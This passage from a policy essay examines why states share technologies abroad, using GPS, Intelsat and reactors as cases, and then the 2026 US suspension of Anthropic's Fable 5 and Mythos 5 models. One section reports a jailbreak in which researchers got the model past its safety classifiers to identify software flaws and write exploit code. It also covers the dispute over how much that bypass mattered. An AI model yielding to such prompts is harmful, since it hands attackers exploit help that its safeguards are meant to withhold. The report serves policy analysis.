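- *D* is the value of discouraging rival systems.
- *C* is the cost of serving foreigners.
- *H* is the harm from hostile use that narrower measures cannot stop.
- *L* is the leverage the owner gives up.

Take the decision to end the deliberate error in GPS, with invented numbers for the yearly value of each term:

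| Term | Before local jamming | After local jamming |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | 6 | 6 |
| *D* | 2 | 2 |
| *C* | 0 | 0 |
| *H* | 10 | 2 |
| *L* | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain from opening | −3 | +5 |

*C* is zero because the satellites already broadcast to everyone. Only *H* changes. Once American forces can block the signal over a battlefield, an accurate signal elsewhere does them much less harm, which turns a loss of 3 into a gain of 5.

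The rule also shows where the two sides disagreed in 1995. The National Research Council thought enemies could already get round the error, which amounts to setting *H* at perhaps 3 and opening at once. Pace and colleagues at RAND wanted a replacement first, and they doubted that accuracy would increase sales much. If *S* is only 1, the two sides of the rule are merely equal after local jamming (1 + 2 against 0 + 2 + 1), so someone who shared these doubts about sales would have needed to believe in *D* to favour the change.

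An owner that cannot reverse its decision has to be more careful. Suppose it opens at the net gain of 5, but there is a probability *p* that *H* jumps to 15 next year. An owner that can close the technology again then gets nothing in the bad case. One that cannot close it loses 8, because 8 − (0 + 15 + 1) = −8. For that year, permanent opening pays only if

5(1 − *p*) > 8*p*,

or when *p* is below 5/13, about 38%. Revocable opening pays at any *p* below 1. A cautious government should therefore be quicker to offer a service than to hand out copies.

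Different terms changed the answer in other cases. Hostile use was hardly an issue in the dispute over domain names. By 2014 the American contract was helping those who wanted a UN body in charge, so giving it up had a higher *D*, while *L* was small. With reactors, *H* fell because buyers could also go to the Soviet Union or Britain, so a refusal from Washington prevented less harm.

*H* can even be negative. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States was safer if its fiercest rivals had technology that prevents accidental nuclear detonations. The United States exchanged some safety information with the Soviet Union, but it did not want to share some of the same technology with China. Ding stresses that such transfers need trust between scientists, which the rule leaves out. A government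 may therefore decline to share a technology even when the rule favours sharing it.

*D* is hard to estimate in advance, and free GPS did not stop Europe from building Galileo. Withholding a technology can also help a rival, as American terms for launching satellites helped persuade Europeans to build Ariane. Ding made a similar point to Wang about American export controls on Nvidia's AI chips, which removed Huawei's biggest competitor from the Chinese market and let Huawei build up customers and reinvest what it earned. Ding added that many Chinese firms still preferred Nvidia's chips and that developers were used to its software. An owner that opens a technology to discourage rivals hopes to create such habits.

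### What a dominant state gains and demands

Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and its supplier cannot exclude anyone. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so each user is tempted to let others pay. The economist Charles Kindleberger saw the stability of the world economy as such a good. According to *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989), he concluded that small and medium-sized countries would not supply enough of it, and that the world needed "one stabilizer", a country with both the power and the motive to supply it alone. Political scientists call such a country a hegemon, and the broader claim that an open world economy depends on one is called hegemonic stability theory.

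A large country can benefit enough from a technology to pay for it alone, even if others use it free. Suppose a navigation system costs 10 a year and brings the world benefits of 100. A country that receives 30 of them can pay the full cost and still gain 20. If 50 countries receive 2 each, none will pay 10 alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. Game Theory 101's *Hegemonic Provision of Public Goods* points out that small countries benefit from a hegemon because they get the good free despite being weak.

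GPS partly fits this reasoning. American users alone gain far more from it than it costs, so the United States would have had reason to run the system without any foreign users. This explains why GPS exists and why foreign use cost so little, but not why Washington promoted the system abroad or spent years making the signal less accurate.

The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner proposed a version that puts security first. As Webb and Krasner describe it, a hegemon promotes openness because openness raises its income and political power without endangering its security. Other countries may not want an open system, so the hegemon uses its resources to "entice or compel" them. Even though openness might make all countries richer, a government will resist it if a dangerous rival gains more than it does. This version fits Atoms for Peace better than Kindleberger's does, since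 the United States offered reactors while keeping bombs and enrichment to itself.

Hegemonic stability theory already partly covers the objection that a hegemon extracts payment or obedience. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) separates a benevolent strand from a coercive one and notes that both assume the issues at stake are public goods. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, Eichengreen (1987) describes a coercive form in which smaller states bear the costs and the hegemon takes most or all of the benefit. Intelsat's early contracts somewhat resembled this, since foreign members were mostly paying for American-built satellites.

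Critics have also disputed the assumption about public goods, since a government can shut foreigners out of its market with a tariff, just as the Pentagon can keep them off its encrypted signal. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reports that critics had concluded from such doubts that a stable, open economy did not need a hegemon and might be better off without one. She thinks they overstate their case. But excludability matters a great deal when a state decides whether to open a technology, because if it can shut foreigners out, it has to choose to let them in.

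Eichengreen also doubts that a hegemon can make other countries cooperate. In his model, two countries share a fixed exchange-rate system, and either can leave by devaluing its currency to sell more abroad. Leaving imposes a cost that the two countries share in proportion to their size. Suppose the gain from devaluing is 5 and the total cost is 20. If the countries are equal, each would bear 10, so neither leaves. If one has only a tenth of world output, it would bear 2, so it devalues. The large country could retaliate, but that would cost it another 18 to win back 5, so it does nothing.

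The United States kept GPS available in Europe after the European Union started Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. Cutting Europe off would have hurt American airlines and armed forces operating there.

In the 1970s, supporters of the simple form of the theory expected American decline to make the world economy less open, but world trade kept growing faster than output. The prediction failed partly because the decline stopped. Webb and Krasner found that the American share of the output of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, fell from 57.7% in 1953 to 40.4% in 1970 and then stayed near 40% until 1986. The episode therefore does not clearly show what happens without a hegemon.

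Satellite navigation is harder to explain with Kindleberger's theory. The European Union and China each built a global system and opened its signal to the world, even though GPS was already free and they would have been expected to let the United States pay. Each wanted a backup in case it lost access to GPS. That protection benefited only the system's owner, but sharing the signal with everyone else added little to the cost. Several owners can therefore supply a public good if each has a private reason to pay for it.

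### Wide adoption at home and abroad

Kindleberger's theory covers what a dominant state supplies to others, while Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers how a state becomes dominant. Ding argues that a state gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology through its own economy faster than its rivals do, even if one of them invented it. Such technologies, like electricity, have so many uses that they can raise productivity across an economy.

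*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, covers his evidence. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms put computers to use more widely, and productivity boomed in the 1990s. Ding gives most of the credit to schools, colleges and other institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers.

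If adoption matters more than invention in deciding which country leads, a leak is not necessarily a serious loss, and one argument for secrecy is weaker. The inventing country can let others use a technology and stay ahead by using it better. Adoption abroad may also speed up adoption at home. For example, Japanese companies made GPS receivers that Americans could buy, and American farmers grew wheat descended from varieties bred in Mexico.

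But the theory is about relative power, and the United States overtook Britain by adopting technology more widely. An owner should therefore be especially slow to share with a rival that learns fast. Suppose a rival's economy is half the size of the owner's and both grow by 2% a year. If the owner opens its technology, its growth rises to 2.5%, thanks to improvements made abroad, and the rival's rises to 4%. Twenty years later the owner is about 10% richer than it would have been, but the rival's economy has grown from 50% of the owner's size to 67%.

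The theory gives an owner reason to share with allies and with countries that adopt slowly, but less reason to share with a rival that trains engineers well. Ding (2023) argued in his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity to spread technology. David Kang, one of the reviewers, objects that China has four times the US population, so it needs only a quarter of US output per person to match the size of the US economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size.

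Wei and Solingen ask when and why a hegemon would accept the spread of its technology abroad, as the United States did with China for several decades. They think Ding's focus on domestic institutions may undervalue dependence and bargaining between states. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* comes closer to an answer for AI. It argues that if bottlenecks make access selective, whoever controls the channels of access has the advantage. On that view, the owner benefits from adoption abroad mainly while it keeps control, which favours offering the technology as a hosted service over giving out copies.

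Such calculations probably did not drive the historical decisions. Drezner complains that Ding's theory offers no way to tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. The gains also take decades to appear, longer than most politicians can wait. Weeden writes that GPS has grown far beyond anything the Reagan, Clinton or Bush administrations thought possible, so the officials who opened it cannot have been counting on the benefits of that growth.

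### What a list of opened technologies leaves out

A list of technologies that states have opened to the world doesn't reveal how often states open their technologies. Suppose 40 state technologies were easy to share and in demand abroad, and states opened ten of them. That is only a quarter, but someone who looked only at those ten could conclude that a technology with both features will usually be opened.

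Closed technologies are also easier to miss. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, the Chamberlen family hid their obstetric forceps so well that nobody found the originals until 1813, when a visitor to their old house in Essex noticed a trapdoor in the floor. A state can hide much more in a classified programme.

Wei and Solingen praise Ding for studying Japan, where the outcome that older theories predicted did not happen. Explaining why governments opened technologies requires similar negative cases, and some of the best come from the same programmes. The United States opened the civilian GPS signal but not the military one, satellites but not rockets, reactors but not bombs, and the Internet's protocols but not their classified version. In each pair, the owner and the period were the same, and the closed technology was more useful in war. These pairs are better evidence of what a state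 will share than successful openings alone, though they all come from one country.

Many openings also came after the owner had lost exclusive control. By 2000, corrections had largely defeated the deliberate error in GPS signals, and other countries were building reactors by 1954. The US government never owned the wheat, and nobody knew what TCP/IP would be worth when researchers published it. Intelsat is the clearest case of the United States sharing a lead it still had and knew was valuable. The United States needed foreign ground stations to make the satellites useful, and it kept a majority of the votes. The other cases are better evidence that states open technologies after secrecy has stopped working than that they give up a working monopoly.

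The recorded motives should also be treated with some caution. The American offer of GPS after the Korean airliner disaster of 1983 is widely remembered as the origin of civilian GPS, but plans for civilian use were older. Papers written before a decision, such as the 1962 satellite law or the 1996 GPS directive, are better evidence than speeches made afterwards, but officials write these papers to win arguments too.

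A government also doesn't always have a single motive. The Transportation and Defense Departments, for example, disagreed over WAAS. In the invented example above, suppose the Transportation Department counts only *S*, while the Pentagon counts *D*, *H* and *L*. Before local jamming, the Pentagon sees a gain of 2 against a loss of 11. Afterwards it sees 2 against 3, and would still slightly oppose a change that leaves the country 5 better off. Clinton's directive helped because it committed the government to ending the error within ten years. The Pentagon could influence the date, but to keep the error indefinitely it would now have to persuade a president to change the policy.

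The departments kept arguing over the GPS budget, and Weeden reports that in 2004 President Bush replaced their joint board with a committee of deputy secretaries. The Defense Department still pays for most of GPS, though many of the benefits go to people whom other departments serve.

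## Foreign access to the most capable AI models in 2025 and 2026

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built the most capable AI models, and the US government does not own them. For most of 2025 and 2026, the companies sold access to almost anyone abroad who could pay, except in countries such as China and Russia. A bank in Nairobi could usually start using a new model on the same day as a bank in Chicago. The companies kept the weights of their best models on computers they owned or rented, so foreign customers were buying a service that someone could later switch off. In June 2026, the US government caused two models to be switched off for almost three weeks.

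### Selling American AI abroad

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated foreign users as customers to win. It proposed exporting the full range of American AI technology, including chips, models, applications and technical standards, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that countries would turn to America's rivals if they were refused this technology. An executive order signed the same day told the Commerce Department to set up an export programme in which groups of companies would offer foreign buyers complete packages, and the government would help with financing and diplomacy. The 1996 GPS directive had followed much the same reasoning, that American firms would gain sales and other countries would have less reason to build or buy an alternative.

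The Trump administration also abandoned a stricter policy, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule required licences for exports of advanced chips to most of the world and controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it. The Commerce Department formally repealed it in November 2026, including the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

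The Diffusion Rule's control on weights applied to copies of a model. A company that kept the weights in Virginia and answered questions from users in Paris was not exporting a copy, and until June 2026 the U.S. government had not used export law to stop such access.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitored conversations and blocked requests that looked dangerous.

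At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

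| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public in many countries | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce required licences for foreign nationals | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce approved a list of American organisations | Nobody | More than 100 American companies and institutions |
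| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | Nobody until the next day | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored public service | The public again | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about others |

Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so Americans lost access under the order too. The Pentagon had a similar problem with civilian GPS, which it could not degrade for foreigners alone. But an AI company has its customers' accounts and payment details, and with some preparation it could check their passports, so a future order of this kind might affect only foreigners.

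By 26 June the government had begun to base access on membership of an approved organisation instead of nationality. According to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), companies on the approved list could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, while other companies still needed one. John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, complained that nobody knew how officials had picked the companies.

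Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic listed its promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026): it would let government evaluators test important new models before release, tell them quickly about serious misuse, and set aside computing power for their research.

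Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve foreign Glasswing partners, but it was still coordinating with the government about which of them could have Mythos 5. The government therefore kept some influence over foreign access without a formal rule.

### The dispute over the safeguards

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

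Anthropic accepted that the method worked but thought it mattered little. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also said it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon researchers had only got the model to do some of this harmless work.

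Anthropic had a motive to play down the problem because it wanted its product back on sale. But it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, had found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

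Lutnick's first letter gave no specific reason for the government's forceful response to a jailbreak that seemed to give attackers little help. Reuters attributed the administration's approach to fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models. Officials may also have worried that one small gap in the safeguards meant there were larger ones, which nobody could rule out in a few days.

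Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible motive. In March the Pentagon had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed, and Anthropic was suing. But hostility cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model that month. The choice may have depended on very few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

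The jailbreak is an especially weak explanation for singling out foreigners, because an American criminal could have used the same trick and the order did not require a licence for him. Export law probably appealed to officials because it let them act at once. Lawfare explains that Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence immediately, without the public comment that new rules usually need. Just Security adds that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

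The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone using a hosted model receives its answers, not the model. Commerce could have argued that the answers were the controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, and that Commerce's export bureau has said potential access to technology alone is not a release. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. The controls ended after 18 days without a court ruling on their legality.

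If officials chose export law mainly for its speed, the June order is weaker evidence that Washington wanted to keep frontier AI from foreigners, though still strong evidence that it can. A foreign government deciding how far to depend on American models would care more about that ability, since it can't be sure what the next commerce secretary will want.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed its order to Anthropic, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it offered a preview only to a small group of partners the administration had approved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but wrote that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the company also said this process should not become the long-term default.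 Because OpenAI complied with a request, the government did not have to defend an order in court or explain publicly who could have the model.

OpenAI restricted access to its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own safety rules. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

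Anthropic and OpenAI each offered a frontier model worldwide while reserving its most dangerous capabilities for selected users. GPS has a similar split between civilian and military signals, but encryption protects the military signal. An AI company relies on training and classifiers to recognise dangerous requests, and someone may find a wording that gets past them. This makes officials' alarm over the jailbreak easier to understand, even if it was minor. It also means that restrictions aimed at cyberattacks can disrupt ordinary work, as they did when Fable 5 went offline for everyone.

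### European plans to build or bargain

European leaders went to a G7 summit the following week with what Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) called "kill-switch fears". The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Technological sovereignty is the ability to use important technology without another government's permission.

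The Commission was more specific in its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, published on 7 July. It wanted Europe to develop its own frontier models and warned of relying on systems "that others can suddenly switch off" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). The Commission had cited a similar fear of dependence to justify Galileo.

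In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, European researchers agreed that the events of June were a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Mythos or Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

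Proposals to build frontier models in Europe face a practical objection. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, said that Mistral, the French AI company, had fallen far behind over two years, and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity. Sevenard and Cook make the same case more harshly, claiming that Europe regulates AI faster than it can supply the energy to run it. Europe would also have to keep paying for new models, because a frontier model falls behind within months, whereas a satellite navigation system can serve its users for years once in orbit.

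Bargaining may not secure lasting access. Anthropic already had customers abroad on 12 June, but its agreements with them could not override a government order. A foreign government would need a promise from Washington, which might still invoke national security in a crisis. Building American data centres in Europe would not remove that risk, because the June order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, but the data centres would give Europe something to threaten in return.

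*How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, by Dada and co-authors, proposes that Europe both support its own AI companies and join other middle powers in negotiating for access. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, South Korea makes high-speed memory, and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. Together, these countries could make a cut-off damaging for the United States.

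Dada estimates that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than 75%. She wants Europe to reach 20% within five years. If the world total only tripled in that time, Europe would have to increase its capacity twelvefold (0.20 × 3 / 0.05). Dada is a partner in a venture capital firm that could profit from the funding reforms she recommends, but her plan does not depend on European models catching up.

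How much Europe should spend on either plan depends partly on how much harm another cut-off would do. The June order did little measurable harm, since Fable 5 was three days old and customers could return to older Claude models or use a competitor's. A ban on all American models after several years of heavy use would be far worse. Geiping rejected comparisons with nuclear weapons because losing access to AI might stop a country's factories and offices from working properly, as well as weakening its defence as the loss of an ally's bomb would.

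### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

In June, Europeans already had another alternative to American services in open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these models, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can recall the copies. In Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7 could also do the work that had alarmed the Commerce Department, so denying foreigners access to Fable 5 could not keep that capability from them.

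The best Chinese models are still behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. If the average lag holds, a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in about January 2027.

A later comparison of test scores also shows a clear gap. In late September 2026, the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, with 58 points. The leading open-weight model was MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which claimed a score of 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE (September 2026). Points do not convert directly into months, and the gap in cyberattack ability may be larger or smaller than the average gap across tests.

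Open-weight models limit how much foreign users would lose if the US government withdrew every American model. A European company with enough chips could still run an open-weight model several months older. That would be tolerable for most office work, but perhaps not for a bank defending itself against attackers who had Mythos 5.

The fallback depends on companies continuing to publish their models. A company can keep its next model closed, and a year-old model would be a much poorer substitute. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on commercial firms to keep publishing, and argued that Europe needed several providers of its own.

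Open Chinese models make withholding access less effective for the United States and more damaging to its own interests. Users who cannot get an American model can use a Chinese one instead, and they may build their software around it. The AI Action Plan had warned of this and encouraged American companies to publish open models too, partly so that other countries would adopt them as standards.

### An alliance and a chip rule on the same day

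The American AI alliance took shape as Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It mainly aims to protect the supply of chips, minerals, energy and equipment. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), its declarations use "super intelligence" for what most people call artificial intelligence. They do not imply that anyone has built an AI far more intelligent than humans.

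In March 2026, European Union member states refused to let the Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). Sweden and Greece had already joined individually. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the alliance, toured Europe to press for membership while saying that EU technology laws kill innovation. The EU joined in June, the same month as the order against Anthropic.

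On 15 November the United States signed a broader San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and proposes five working groups, including one on adopting AI in important industries.

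EU countries had objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The EU was not among the first signatories of the declaration. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, citing the newspaper *La Repubblica*, reported that it was expected to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The article adds that the declaration is not binding and does not guarantee Europe any share of AI models or chips. Intelsat's treaty, by contrast, specified its members' votes and their share of the satellites.

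On the day of the signing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, also issued a new rule restricting the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The rule would affect three of the United States' nine partners. BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology", as long as nobody used sensitive technology to threaten its security.

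Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could get around existing controls by renting computing time on those chips in a data centre elsewhere in Asia. The chips never went to China, and Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or several other countries. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

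Commerce also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American-linked or approved buyers. Holland & Knight says that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's exemptions and may face immediate disruption. These countries evidently did not get unrestricted access to the chips by joining the alliance.

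Commerce may have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Unlike the June order, the rule aims mainly at companies from a rival state, took effect on 19 November with a period for comments, and is public, so a data centre in Singapore can read the conditions before it signs up a customer.

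China used the signing to present itself as the more open power. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, opposed closed groups of countries and said AI should benefit all humanity. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, had 37 members by late November, while Pax Silica had 26 signatories, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed working with Beijing on AI for hospitals and factories.

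## Whether the same incentives would hold for superintelligence

The companies that sold frontier AI abroad in 2025 and 2026 needed foreign customers, and their competitors were only months behind. A nation with a superintelligence might feel neither pressure. The argument from precedent predicts that it would open its system anyway, because a superintelligence would share the features that made opening pay before. That claim combines several others, which are easier to judge separately:

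1. Serving foreigners would cost the owner little.
2. Foreign use would bring the owner something it wanted.
3. Refusing foreigners would push them to build rival systems.
4. The owner could stop dangerous users without shutting out everyone else.
5. Opening would not cost the owner leverage that it valued more.
6. The government would have time to recognise these incentives and act on them.
7. Whoever controlled the system would respond to them much as the US government did.
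8. So a nation that built a superintelligence would open it.

Premises 1 to 5 match the terms of the rule that opening a technology is worthwhile when *S* + *D* > *C* + *H* + *L*, where *S* is the return from foreign use, *D* the discouragement of rivals, *C* the cost of service, *H* the harm from hostile use and *L* the loss of leverage. They don't all have to be true for opening to be worthwhile, since a large return can offset a large cost. Premises 6 and 7 have no term in the rule, which depends on somebody doing the calculation in time.

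### Cheap copies and scarce chips

Copying a trained model to another data centre costs almost nothing, and using one has become cheaper. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month. That was roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but prices were falling fast.

Each answer still occupies a chip that the owner could use for something else. Suppose the owner has 1,000 units of computing power and, when it already uses *x* units at home, one more is worth 100/*x*. The last of its 1,000 units is then worth 0.1. If foreigners pay 0.15 a unit, the owner rents units out until it uses only about 667 at home, where 100/*x* = 0.15, so a third of its capacity serves foreigners. Suppose the system then gets so good at research that home use doubles in value, to 200/*x*. The last unit is now worth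 0.2 at home, more than the 0.15 foreigners pay, so the owner keeps all 1,000.

Foreigners would presumably value a better system more too. If their offer also doubled, to 0.3, a third of the capacity would again go abroad. The cost premise therefore depends on whether foreigners could still offer something the owner wanted.

### What foreigners could still offer

The United States and its AI companies currently have plenty of reasons to share AI with other countries. Foreign customers help pay for the next model, and friendly governments help Washington achieve its policy goals. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States has had to work with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict sales of AI chips, and that a leading state might share AI to win such support.

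A state whose AI could do most kinds of work would need less foreign money and fewer foreign engineers. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) identifies reputation as the main restraint on great powers breaking a treaty that nobody could enforce. Their reputation would be especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gained from trading with each other, but Finke considers it uncertain whether they would.

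The theory of comparative advantage suggests that the owner would still gain from some trade. Suppose one unit of the owner's computing power can produce 100 tonnes of steel or 100 doses of medicine, while a foreign worker can produce 4 tonnes or 1 dose. The owner is better at both, but it gives up one dose for each tonne of steel it makes, while the foreign worker gives up only a quarter of a dose. If they trade half a dose for each tonne, both gain. The owner's gain may be tiny, though. If foreign workers can supply 1,000 tonnes in all, the owner saves 500 doses, which is 0.05% of its output if it could otherwise make a million.

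Some foreign goods would keep their value better than labour. Intelligence doesn't create copper deposits, and a state whose AI had designed a better chip would still need Dutch chipmaking machines until it had built replacements. That state would have much more reason to seek good relations with countries that have mines, factories and good sites for power stations than to serve a poor country that could offer only customers.

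### Discouraging rivals or preventing them

Fear of rival systems helped keep GPS free. A superintelligence closed to foreigners would frighten other governments far more than a closed navigation signal would, so fear of rivals might also favour opening it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading state could promise to share the benefits so that other countries would lose less by staying out of a race.

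They also warn that sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect. Suppose a lagging country has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs it 15. Racing is then worth 5 on average (0.2 × 100 − 15), so a credible promise of 10 persuades it to stay out. If the leader also shares technology that raises the lagging country's chance to 30%, racing is worth 15 and the promise is no longer enough. On this reasoning, a leader worried about rivals should offer medicines or money and keep the design to itself.

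With a large enough lead, the owner might not need to offer anything. Washington could do little about Galileo except write letters and negotiate. The owner of a superintelligence might be able to disable a rival's data centres or buy up the chips it needed. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists milder methods, such as pressing other governments to ban competing projects and using American influence over the chip supply chain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Bostrom expects that superintelligence could follow it quickly.)

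Trying to stop rivals from developing superintelligence would be dangerous if they had nuclear weapons. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war among the threats that other countries might make against an American project that excluded them. Only the United States had nuclear bombs until 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet nuclear programme.

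The danger gives even a dominant state some reason to share. Dennis and colleagues think that if the United States gained an "extremely dominant position" in AI, it might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They add that such offers would face greater political and security obstacles than sharing with friends. Reassurance requires much less than full access, since a rival that received cheap medicine and a promise of non-aggression might be reassured without ever using the system.

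### Whether an owner could refuse only the dangerous users

The Pentagon stopped degrading GPS for everyone once it could jam the signal over a battlefield without affecting it elsewhere. Porteous and Kaplan want AI policy to develop similarly. They accept that broad limits may help for a while, but they think a more lasting approach would be for providers to verify their customers' identities, monitor use and refuse service to users identified as dangerous. Targeted restriction suits AI better than GPS in one respect, because a company that hosts a model sees every account and request.

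A jammer, though, affects everyone within range, whereas a provider has to identify dangerous people before it can refuse them, and they can hide behind front companies, resellers or stolen accounts. Suppose a hosted model has 100 million foreign users, of whom 1,000 intend serious harm. Checks that catch 99% of the dangerous users and block 0.1% of the others would let 10 dangerous users through and cut off about 100,000 harmless ones.

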